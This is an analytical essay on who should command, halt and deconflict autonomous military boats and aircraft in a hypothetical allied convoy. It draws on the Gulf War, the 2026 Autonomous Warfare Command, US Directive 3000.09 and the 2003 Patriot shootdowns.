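General Norman Schwarzkopf commanded all US forces in the Gulf War and appointed an Air Force general, Charles Horner, as joint force air component commander. Horner's staff wrote one daily schedule, the air tasking order, for the aircraft of the US services and their allies. Horner had flown over North Vietnam and would not divide Iraq into route packages. The coalition flew more than 100,000 missions in 43 days and sent aircraft from several services and countries against the same targets on the same night.

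Horner's control was less complete than his title suggests. The Marines kept their Harrier jets and a share of their other strike aircraft for their own troops. Army helicopters and most flights defending the fleet stayed outside the arrangement. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a large study that the Air Force commissioned, describes how the carriers' communications could not handle the daily schedule, so aircraft had to carry copies to the ships. Army corps commanders complained that Horner's planners attacked too few of the targets they had asked for, and Schwarzkopf had a deputy set priorities among those targets.

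In the Gulf War, having a single air commander made it much easier to concentrate aircraft than having two or three would have. But Horner also had five months to prepare, an enemy air force that soon stopped fighting, and so many aircraft that helping one service rarely meant refusing another. A 1986 law had strengthened theatre commanders, so Schwarzkopf could settle the kind of arguments that Westmoreland's subordinates had taken to Washington during the Vietnam War. The war is good evidence that a single commander can work given time to prepare, ample forces and a strong superior, but much weaker evidence that one would work in a strait where there are too few boats and the staffs have only just met.

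### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is to have "service-like authorities", which suggests powers over equipment, money and careers like those of the Army or Navy. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army is creating its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) traces to a memo of 1 October.

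It is still unclear who would direct the machines in a fight. The best clue is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill, which proposed a similar command in June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) quotes the bill as making the proposed command responsible for "operational employment through other combatant commands". Combatant commands are headquarters that direct US forces in a region, such as Europe, or for a function, such as transport.

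The word "through" can mean two things. The new command might train and equip autonomous units and then hand them to the regional commander, who would direct both M's boats and H's frigates. US Special Operations Command generally provides its units this way. Or the new command might keep directing its units while they operate in another commander's region. H and M would then have no common superior below the defence secretary, who would be nearly as remote from them as the president was from Hawaii in 1941.

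The first meaning is more likely. Military Times reports that Hegseth wants to move decisions and money "closer to frontline units to combatant commands", though this was about buying and developing equipment. The command's approved mission is mostly to build and sustain unmanned forces with industry, and it does not mention the regional commanders. Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) noted that it was still unclear in June how the Senate's version would work with the autonomous warfare group that US Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, was setting up.

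Even after a full handover gave a regional commander operational control of the boats, the Autonomous Warfare Command could alter their behaviour in the middle of an operation if it kept the update channel. Special forces do not present this problem. The order that transfers the boats should therefore also state who may update them, and when.

Sources disagree about whether the command needs a new law. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command. The law firm Greenberg Traurig argues in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the commander would need Senate confirmation and that the special powers over budgets and purchasing might need legislation. The law firm's argument is stronger because it identifies the statute and President Trump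 re-established US Space Command the same way in 2019.

The Senate bill would help but would not require anyone to act. Liang describes it as a mandate, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes it as "permitting the establishment" of the command, and Senator Tim Kaine, who voted for the amendment, called it "permissive, not mandatory". The House bill has no such provision. At the end of November, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a common text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. By early December, support for including the command in that text looked weak, judging by the title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

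Money is a bigger problem. The Pentagon had asked for nearly $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in 2027. More than $53 billion was to come from a reconciliation bill, a kind of spending bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the new command's start-up money was to come from such a bill too. In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the bill would probably not pass, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

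The Pentagon is going ahead regardless. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January and a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, if Congress passes nothing, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The headquarters will most likely open more or less on time, but with much less money than its founders wanted and with powers delegated by the secretary, which a later secretary could take back.

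### A robotic systems commander at sea

The US Navy is considering an arrangement much closer to the one in the strait. In February 2026 its head, Admiral Daryl Caudle, proposed adding a commander for robotic and autonomous systems to the staff of a strike group, which is typically an aircraft carrier and its escorts under one admiral. Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* (2026) quotes him comparing the post to "a joint task force commander just for these systems alone" and admitting that the Navy was "not there yet".

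H and M would then both work for the strike group's admiral, who could settle a dispute in minutes and might well be on the same ship as one of them. Of all the American plans, this one would have served Kimmel and Short best. But the admiral's existing subordinates are each responsible for a job, such as strikes, air and missile defence, sea combat or information warfare, while the robotic systems commander would be responsible for a type of equipment. The officer in charge of sea combat may want ten boats to chase attack craft while the air defence officer wants the same ten spread out to watch for missiles.

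A support relationship inside the strike group would deal with this. The admiral would name the officer whom the robotic systems commander supports in each phase of the operation, and could change the choice as the threat changed. Caudle also described the new officer as an adviser to the strike group's commander. An adviser would leave the boats with the existing subordinates, so the Navy will have to choose between the two arrangements.

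### A separate command or existing units

The best argument for a separate autonomous command is that it could learn faster. If every fleet, division and air wing has its own few drones, each discovers the same jamming trick separately and waits for its own supplier to fix it. A command with its own engineers could find the answer once and send it to everyone the same day. It could also promote people for their skill with drones. That is hard in services whose senior officers built their careers in ships, tanks and aircraft and must choose between another destroyer and a thousand small boats. Drones in the air, on the water and on land also share much of their software, although they belong to different services.

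Committee staff told Defense One that Ukraine partly inspired the Senate proposal. Ukraine set up a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024 but also kept drone units inside ordinary brigades, so both sides can cite it. Hegseth thinks the important lesson from Ukraine is to build a system that can adapt, but that argument is more about how a military develops and buys its drones than about who sends them into battle.

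The best argument for keeping autonomous systems inside existing units is that it helps in combat. A frigate's crew who have operated six autonomous boats for a year can recognize when one has found something. They would not have to ask another headquarters for help, and nobody could withdraw the boats mid-attack to use them elsewhere. AFA (2026), a statement by the Air & Space Forces Association, quotes the retired general David Deptula's warning that machines under a separate command "risk being separated from the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight". The association also objects to building a command around one type of weapon, because an uncrewed aircraft has more in common with a crewed aircraft than with a robot submarine. Critics who spoke to Responsible Statecraft expect a new headquarters to cause duplication and waste, when the Pentagon had been considering cutting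 the number of combatant commands from 11 to 8.

The association exists to promote the Air Force and Space Force, which stand to lose money and influence. But its point about separating machines from the responsible commander would be just as valid coming from the Navy, and the events of 1941 support it. The argument for faster learning is also sound. The two arguments are compatible if a separate command develops the machines and trains their operators, and the regional or local commander directs them in battle. The association would not accept even that, since it wants the developers of crewed and uncrewed aircraft to work together.

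This division of labour gets harder to maintain as a war goes on. If the enemy finds a way to blind M's boats and engineers write a fix by the next day, those engineers are part of the battle, and a local commander has to trust a change that nobody there has tried.

### A choice for the strait

A support relationship is the best choice for H and M if they have a common superior. The superior should order M to support H from the time the convoy enters the strait until the last ship leaves, and each commander should send the other a liaison officer. H would then say what needs protecting and M would choose how to protect it, so M's force would not be divided and M would remain answerable for everything the force does.

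This gives each decision to the officer who knows more about it. H can see that a tanker has lost power and is falling behind. M knows which boats are low on fuel and that a coded limit keeps eight boats out of the eastern channel. If H had tactical control of M's force, H would have to learn such details in a few days and might break up the pairs of boats and aircraft that make the force useful, much as the Marines feared in 1968. A single commander would be better still in principle, but Horner had five months to make that work, and the convoy will be through the strait in a few hours.

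The order should include numbers, because a general duty to help would leave H and M arguing about how much help is enough. In the earlier example, five of the 15 craft attacking H's side got through. It takes two of M's boats to stop one craft, so ten boats could have stopped those five if they arrived in time. The superior could require M to keep ten boats ready to cross to H's side throughout the passage. The other 30 could still stop 15 craft on the left. A boat half a mile away needs only 45 seconds to cross at 40 knots, so most of the three minutes in the voluntary case was spent on the request. If M approves the crossing before the convoy sails, the boats can leave as soon as H asks for them.

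M might still hold the boats back, perhaps because a second attack is developing on the left, and the superior will not always be able to settle the disagreement within a minute or two. The order therefore has to resolve the most likely disagreement in advance, for instance by giving the tankers priority over everything else, including M's own boats.

If H and M belong to countries with no common commander, no one can order this relationship. Their governments can still agree in writing to most of its terms, including the same ten boats, period and priorities, and can give H coordinating authority over the planning. M's government could withdraw the boats at any time, so H should put more warships on the exposed side and plan a passage that the convoy could survive without the boats. If convoys ran every week for a year, building a joint headquarters under a single commander would start to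 seem worth the effort.

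## Writing down who may order, refuse and stop

The order that puts M in support of H sets aside ten boats for H's side of the convoy, but it leaves many smaller decisions open. If one of those boats is about to fire and a ferry comes round the headland, somebody has to stop the attack, and both staffs need to know who before the convoy sails. They can write this down in an authority table, which lists the decisions people will have to make about a force. Each row names who decides, whom that officer must consult first and who may veto the decision.

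To add national limits, suppose that H and M come from two allied countries and that a coalition commander is the superior of both, but only within the authority their governments have transferred.

### Filling in the table

The two staffs can find the rows by talking through the passage, from the first order to the return of the last boat, and noting each point at which somebody has to choose. They should enter posts rather than people's names, because watches change during the night. They also have to distinguish consultation, which leaves M free to carry on, from a veto. A first draft for M's force might look like this:

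| Decision | Who decides | Whom they must consult | Who may veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the mission | Coalition commander | H and M | M's government |
| Set the area | Coalition commander | H and M | M's government |
| Choose target types | M | H and M's legal adviser | Coalition commander, M's government |
| Approve an attack | M | H, if time allows | H, if a crewed ship is in the line of fire |
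| Change a task | M for all boats, H for the ten reserved boats | Nobody | Nobody |
| Refuse a task | M | H | Coalition commander, within M's national limits |
| Abort an attack | | | |
| Recall the force | M | H | Coalition commander, unless M's government ordered the recall |
| Update software | M | H and the supplier | M's government |
| Read logs | M, and H after an incident near H's ships | The supplier, on technical questions | M's government, for secret parts |

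An abort stops an attack that has begun, while a recall brings the vehicles home. The draft leaves the abort row empty because everyone on M's staff assumed that whoever approves an attack will also cancel it if necessary. Suppose M approves an attack and turns to another screen. Twenty seconds later, H's lookout sees a ferry behind the target. The boat still fires, because H's staff can't reach M in time and M's watch officer doesn't feel entitled to cancel M's order.

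The fix is to give M and M's watch officer the right to abort any attack, and to give H the same right for attacks within two miles of H's ships. Each of them may abort without consulting anyone, and nobody may veto an abort, but only M may restart the attack.

The row for changing a task has the opposite fault, because two officers can give orders to the ten reserved boats. H sends them to the right of the convoy. Thirty seconds later M sees attack craft on the left and calls them back. Both orders are valid, so the boats obey the later one. At 40 knots they have gone a third of a mile and need another thirty seconds to return, so they protect neither side for a minute, and H may still be counting on them. To fix this, M should be the only officer who can change a task. M signs the order to cross before the convoy sails, and H may trigger only that order. After that, only M can turn the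 boats round, and the recall message must also go to H.

Several people can safely share the power to stop an attack because their orders to stop cannot contradict each other. An unnecessary abort can still do serious harm if the attack craft then reaches a tanker, so H may stop only attacks near H's own ships.

A row that names a holder can still fail if that person doesn't answer. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons addresses a similar problem. It requires every barrier to approval to have a designated owner, a timeline and an escalation path, and the applicant alerts the defence secretary's office after 30 days of silence, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. In the strait the limit would have to be more like 15 seconds, after which M's watch officer decides.

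The table can also be wrong because someone it doesn't list can act. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes "kill switch" anxieties among British politicians, whose forces rely on American technology. The White House memorandum's limits on suppliers do little to reassure an ally that fears the US government itself. M's staff should therefore ask the engineers who is technically able to stop the boats, and compare the answer with the table.

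Logs are easy to neglect because nobody needs them until something goes wrong. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. According to Liang, the Senate's draft defence bill would require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. H could use such records to find out why a boat nearly hit a frigate, but only if H has a right to see them.

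### Rules of engagement and national caveats

Rules of engagement, a military's orders on when and how its people may use force, attach conditions to several rows. A national caveat works like a veto a government uses in advance. If M's government forbids attacks in a neutral neighbour's waters, the staffs should record the ban in the row for setting the area, along with who can lift it and how long that takes. If only a minister can lift the ban, H should treat it as fixed for the whole passage.

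H also needs to see the conditions on M's force because the two countries' rules may differ. Suppose H may fire on any craft that ignores a warning and comes within a mile, while M may fire only after the enemy has fired. Without knowing this, H could leave a gap for M's boats to cover, even though they may not fire first. There is no established way to combine such rules. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* lists how to do so as a research question for the US Air Force, along with what legally gives an autonomous system its nationality.

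Engineers can code some of these rules as fixed limits, but usually only the part that a sensor can measure.

| Rule | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks in neutral waters | Positions of the boat and the target | Very little, unless the border is disputed |
| Attack only enemy attack craft | Whether the shape matches a known type | Whether an unfamiliar vessel is one |
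| Fire only on craft that are about to attack | Speed, course and distance | What the crew intends |
| No excessive harm to civilians | How many vessels are nearby, and how close | Whether the harm would be excessive |

Even a limit that seems precise can fail when the situation changes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for single tanks thought to belong to the formation. M would have the same problem with six attack craft that had slipped in among the fishing fleet. The coded limit could require the boats to track each craft continuously and to ask M again if they lose it.

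### Why proportionality is hard to code

The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an attack craft is one mile from a tanker with 25 people aboard, and a fishing boat with a crew of four is close beside the craft. M's software estimates that firing would probably kill one of the fishermen. At 40 knots the craft will reach the tanker in 90 seconds, and nothing else can stop it. Many commanders would fire, and most lawyers would probably accept that.

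Suppose that the craft's engine has failed and it is drifting away from the convoy, with the same fishing boat beside it. The estimated harm is the same, but a frigate can deal with the craft ten minutes from now, after the fishermen have left, so killing one of them now would be excessive. A programmer could account for speed and course, but the drifting craft might be carrying the mines that would close the strait next week. The value of stopping it depends on the rest of the battle, and often on things that no boat's sensors can detect.

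Grimal and Pollard proposed giving people and objects numerical values. Somebody would still have to decide how many fishermen's lives a tanker is worth, which is a moral judgement even if a committee makes it months earlier. M would also have to answer for the result without having chosen the values.

It is more useful to code a limit into the software, such as a ban on any attack estimated to kill more than one civilian. But M shouldn't treat every attack within the limit as permitted, because killing one fisherman to sink a worthless dinghy would still be unlawful. The boats could attack under M's general approval when no civilian is anywhere near the target, hold fire when the estimate exceeds the limit, and refer every other case to M. This keeps the judgement with a person, but M may have only 90 seconds to make it.

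### What Directive 3000.09 requires

If M's force were American, existing policy would limit how M could fill in the table. The rule on appropriate levels of human judgement comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, and does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask for more input. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive leaves out unarmed vehicles, so it would not cover M's unarmed search aircraft, even if H fired at what they found.

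The row for approving an attack largely determines how the directive classifies the boats. If M picks each target or one particular flotilla, the boats are semi-autonomous and need no senior review, as long as they have no mode with greater autonomy. If M approves attacks on any attack craft in the strait, the boats choose their own targets, because a type of vessel does not count as a specific group. Three senior Pentagon officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy defence secretary can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need.

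Weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, as long as an operator can intervene and the targets are equipment. M's boats might qualify while guarding the tankers, although it is debatable whether an attack craft with people aboard counts as equipment. They would lose the exemption if the coalition commander sent them to hunt the same craft in harbour. A substantial change in the algorithms can also require a new review, so M may not be free to accept a software update even if the supplier and H agree to it.

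The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest when the White House ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The new text was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it. In the same article, a Pentagon official says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The House's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Because the directive may change,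 any authority table based on it should state which version it uses.

Australia's policy on military AI, published in March 2026, is much less specific. It requires lawful use, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion. It also commits Australia to legal reviews of new weapons, but does not yet define the standard for a commander who approves an attack that AI has recommended.

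In the article's hypothetical case, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation that an ally's AI model has made with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has to ask a lawyer over the radio whether to apply the ally's standard or Australia's. Australian law governs the decision, but the article argues that in practice Australians working with allies follow whichever standard the ally has built into the tool.

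The American directive is stronger on what must happen before a weapon enters service, because it names the responsible officials and what they must check. It would not help the officer much in those 90 seconds, because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. Just Security notes that American diplomats described the term in 2016 as deliberately vague, since the right level of judgement depends on the situation. H and M can fill this gap by making sure the row for approving an attack states whose national rules apply. The Cove also suggests requiring a second officer's approval for riskier attacks.

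### Making decisions in advance

Kate Devitt proposes that commanders write advance control directives for decisions that people cannot make properly at the time. She models these on advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. The control directives would cover autonomous systems that act too fast to follow or in numbers too large to supervise. They would also cover very slow missions, such as a long undersea patrol, on which a human supervisor would soon stop paying attention.

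Before signing, the commander would have to learn how the system behaves through simulations, exercises and trials. A simulation can slow a rapid exchange enough for officers to think about each choice, or compress a month's patrol into an afternoon. M's staff could replay an attack by 15 craft at a tenth of its real speed, debate every shot with the legal adviser, and turn their conclusions into conditions for the boats. After an accident, an inquiry could compare what the boats did with what M had signed.

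The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because a patient decides about their own body, whereas M would be deciding about fishermen who haven't agreed to anything. A doctor can also interpret a directive that doesn't quite fit the case, which is what machines are worst at. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, offers a method rather than a finished legal instrument, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for it.

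The method should work well for shooting down a missile heading for a tanker, because sensors can check the conditions and civilians are rarely near the missile. For attacks near fishing boats, M should sign only for situations that the staff have rehearsed, and have the autonomous boats refer the rest.

### Publishing the rules

H can read M's table because the two staffs wrote it together. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, wants countries to share this kind of information before their forces meet. In February 2026, more than 200 people from Australia, Britain and the United States tested about thirty autonomous systems off Australia's east coast. Earlier exercises in the series had shown that the three navies could control one another's vehicles. In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli argues that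 the agreements on who may authorise these systems to act have not kept up, so an ally's machine could open fire and draw the United States into an escalation it did not choose.

Oktenli proposes that allies publish national authority profiles. Each would state what kinds of attack a country's systems may carry out, what triggers a human review and how to call off a pending action. Allied forces would also share a tested procedure for halting any system, whichever country it belongs to, and governments would agree in advance how to tell each other about autonomous attacks and review them.

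The profiles would need dates, because policies change and an ally relying on last year's profile could be badly wrong about what a British boat would do. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports Britain's public position that weapons which select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". By June 2026, British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

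A shared halt procedure would have prevented the ferry accident, but an enemy who stole the key to it could stop every country's boats at once. Giving each ally its own key, valid only near that ally's ships, would be safer.

Publishing the rules also helps an enemy exploit them. Suppose M's boats hold fire whenever a civilian vessel is within 200 metres of the target, unless M approves the shot. The enemy sends 15 attack craft, each beside a fishing boat, and they cover the last two miles in three minutes. If M needs 20 seconds for each decision, M can judge nine of them, and the other six get through before anyone has decided what to do about them. If M's watch officer could also approve attacks, the two of them could judge 18 in the same time.

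An enemy may also want the boats to fire, because killing a fisherman from a neutral country might help the enemy more than damaging a tanker would. Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking the Pentagon whether it had assessed attempts to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons so that the United States would lose its bases and overflight rights abroad.

Secrecy offers limited protection because, as Oktenli recognises, an enemy can learn the rules by provoking the systems and watching how they respond. Oktenli still wants to publish what triggers a human review, but doesn't explain how to keep that from helping the enemy. A better compromise is to publish who has authority over each decision and that the systems can be halted, and to give the exact distances and thresholds only to allies. H needs all of them because H has to know which craft M's boats will leave alone.

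M could also change the 200-metre distance from one passage to the next and tell H each time, as long as it never falls below what the fishermen's safety requires. M should still plan on the enemy learning it. If the convoy could not survive that, it needs a second officer to approve attacks or more frigates on the exposed side, rather than a vaguer rule, which would confuse H at least as much as the enemy.

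## Keeping the two forces out of each other's way

Both staffs know from the authority table who may stop an attack, but a gunner on one of H's frigates still can't tell whether a small fast boat approaching at night belongs to M or to the enemy. Deconfliction keeps forces from colliding with, blocking or firing on one another, without requiring them to cooperate. Staffs do it mainly by dividing up space and time, and by fitting vehicles with devices that identify them. Human crews have often coped with vague or outdated boundaries because they understood what the boundaries were for, whereas M's boats will follow an outdated boundary exactly.

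### Six tools

| Tool | What it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Each force moves and fires freely on its own side | Crossing the line, or firing across it, without the other side's agreement |
| Altitude block | Aircraft fly freely within one layer of air | Leaving the layer without clearance |
| Timed zone | One force uses an area until a set time, and the other uses it afterwards | Staying late or arriving early |
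| Fire support coordination line | Quick attacks beyond the line, after a warning to the commanders affected | Air attacks short of the line without the land commander's clearance |
| Kill box | Air attacks inside a marked box without further coordination | Entry by aircraft with no assignment there, and in some boxes artillery fire through it |
| Electronic identification | Treating a vehicle that replies correctly as friendly | Firing on that vehicle |

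H and M could use altitude blocks, with M's aircraft below 1,000 feet and H's helicopters between 1,500 and 2,500. The blocks protect aircraft from each other, but not from a shell or missile that passes through both layers. A timed zone might give M's boats the eastern channel until 02:00 and H's frigates the same channel from 02:10. This arrangement needs no radio contact once both sides have the times, but it stops working if the convoy is half an hour late.

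The fire support coordination line comes from land warfare. Under a US definition reprinted in Slovaronline's *Fire Support Coordination Line*, a land or amphibious commander sets the line after consulting other commanders, and anyone who attacks beyond it must inform the affected commanders early enough for them to react. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, the line was so far forward that Iraqi Republican Guard units escaped, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint Fire Drill* (1998). The Army's artillery couldn't reach them, and the Air Force had no permission to attack. H could draw a similar line three miles ahead of the leading ship. M's boats could attack beyond it after sending a short message, but would need H's clearance closer in, where a stray shot could hit a tanker.

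Planners in South Korea and West Germany devised kill boxes in the late 1970s as squares on a shared grid. The current US manual, Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), is restricted, but FlyAndWire (2025), a hobbyist site, summarises the doctrine. In a blue kill box, assigned aircraft may attack surface targets without asking the headquarters that set up the box, and artillery may not fire through it. In a purple box, artillery may fire too, so planners have to separate shells from aircraft by altitude, time or distance.

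A kill box removes the need to coordinate, but according to FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part III Planning and Terminology* (2025), it does not by itself grant authority to engage. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the joint force commander responsible for the area has that authority and may delegate it. If the staffs opened a box for M's aircraft, the aircraft would still need M's approval to attack.

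In electronic identification, usually called identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar unit sends a coded signal and a transponder aboard the aircraft or vessel replies. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the transponder may have failed, its codes may be out of date, or the vessel may be a fishing boat that never had one. If one transponder in 100 fails without warning, two of M's 200 vehicles will not reply on an average night.

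### What a machine needs to know about a line

A frigate's captain can follow an instruction to keep clear of the tanker anchorage until the convoy has passed, but an autonomous boat needs that limit written as five data entries.

| Entry | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact coordinates | Seven points on a named map grid | The two forces put the line in different places |
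| Start and end time | 02:00:00 to 05:30:00, universal time | Boats obey last night's line |
| Version number | 7 | A boat holding two lines can't tell which is newer |
| Owner | M's watch officer | Two officers publish different changes |
| Rule for missing updates | After 60 seconds of silence, go to the waiting area | A boat out of contact obeys an old line indefinitely |

H and M must both agree to any change in the boundary between them, but only one of them should publish it. Otherwise, two different versions may both be numbered 8. M's headquarters can broadcast the current version number every few seconds, so that a boat holding version 6 that receives the number 7 can request the version it missed. A boat that receives nothing can't determine whether the line has moved, so it needs a waiting area that is assigned to M in every version, and H needs that area marked on its chart.

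American kill boxes were a limit that existed in manuals but not in the computers. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) explains that the services published their first kill box manual in 2005 and assumed that the software for the daily airspace order would soon include the new measure, but it never did. The Air Force decided in 2007 to replace the system that produced the order and stopped paying for major upgrades, but the replacement had still not arrived in 2022. The order remained in a format based on 2003 doctrine. The 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual therefore contained instructions that nobody could carry out digitally, and the people who wrote them didn't know this.

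Officers in the field devised local workarounds. In December 2021, after a review had uncovered the problem, the services tested a way to build kill boxes from entries that the old format accepted. But staffs still had to track by hand which boxes were open. An autonomous boat can't improvise a workaround, and a limit that its software can't read has no effect on it.

Lines also change often. Fillman and DeFore mention up to 12 updates a day to the airspace order at the start of large campaigns, or one every two hours. A convoy at 12 knots covers 24 nautical miles in two hours, which may be the whole length of the strait. H and M would do better to load a schedule of timed lines before the convoy sails, and send a change only when the convoy falls behind or something goes wrong.

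### How far back the boats must stay

Suppose a tanker loses power and drifts towards M's side of the boundary. H needs room to bring a frigate round it, so M agrees to give up some water at once. One of M's boats is heading straight for that water at 20 metres a second. The change takes 90 seconds to arrive, because officers have to enter and sign it and the network has to pass it on. The boat travels 1,800 metres in that time, and it may be 50 metres from where its navigation system puts it. To be sure that the boat hears about the new line before crossing it, M must have kept it this far from any water that H might suddenly need:

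20 × 90 + 50 = 1,850 metres

If the change arrives in 10 seconds, the margin falls to 20 × 10 + 50 = 250 metres.

The difference matters in a narrow strait. If M's side is six kilometres wide, a 1,850-metre margin takes up nearly a third of it, and a 250-metre margin about 4 per cent. The ten boats that M holds ready for H would also have to wait behind the margin. They would need about 92 seconds to reach the line with the wider margin and 12 or 13 with the narrower one, while an attack craft covers two nautical miles in three minutes.

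Nearly all of the longer margin comes from the delay. Halving the position error would cut the margin by 25 metres, the same as getting a message 1.25 seconds sooner. Navigation matters more when the delay is only 10 seconds. If an enemy jammed the satellite signals and the position error grew to 500 metres, the boats would need a margin of 700 metres, and they would still need 500 with no delay at all. The formula also leaves out the distance a boat needs to turn, which M's staff would have to measure in trials. M's aircraft need more room because they are faster. At 50 metres a second, their margin would be 4,550 metres with the long delay and 550 with the short one.

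A fast network allows a small margin only if it is also reliable, because the formula assumes that the message gets through. Suppose M has cut the delay to 10 seconds, but one boat's radio fails just before the line moves. Under the 60-second rule for missing updates, that boat carries on for up to a minute, so it needs a margin of roughly 1,250 metres. M could shorten the rule to 10 seconds, but then every brief radio fault would send boats to the waiting area and leave gaps in the convoy's defence.

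H and M can avoid much of this by agreeing on changes in advance. If they decide at 02:00 that the line will move at 02:05, every boat in contact has time to confirm the change and get clear. The margin then only has to cover errors in position and in the boats' clocks, and a clock that is five seconds slow adds 100 metres to it. When a change can't wait, the frigate can stay out of the new water until M's headquarters reports that all nearby boats have left. This takes longer, but H doesn't have to guess where the boats are.

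### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failures of deconfliction around a highly automated weapon involved the US Army's Patriot system during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot combines a radar, a computer and missile launchers, and was used there to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

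According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Patriot system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode.

Two headquarters had authority over the batteries. According to the British inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), a US Air Force general's air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence. The land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's batteries. Hawley instead writes that the Patriot units were under the Air Force's operational control. In either case, the rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defence.

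Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment interrogated the aircraft and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they launched a missile that killed both people aboard. The British summary does not give the battery's operating mode, but Defense Science Board (2005), the summary of a review by Pentagon advisers, describes Patriot operations in the war as largely automatic.

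The British board of inquiry found many contributing faults. The Tornado's transponder had passed a check on the ground, but it had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, and there was no firm evidence that it had responded to any identification query during the mission. The missile battery could have used a simpler, unencrypted code as a backup, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working in isolation, not that its software chose to fire.

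The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The planners of the return routes had not considered where the Patriots were. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but pilots could use it only if they knew about the failure.

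US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings are more useful to H and M because they explain how two crews could both follow their procedures and still have a fatal accident.

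A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported.

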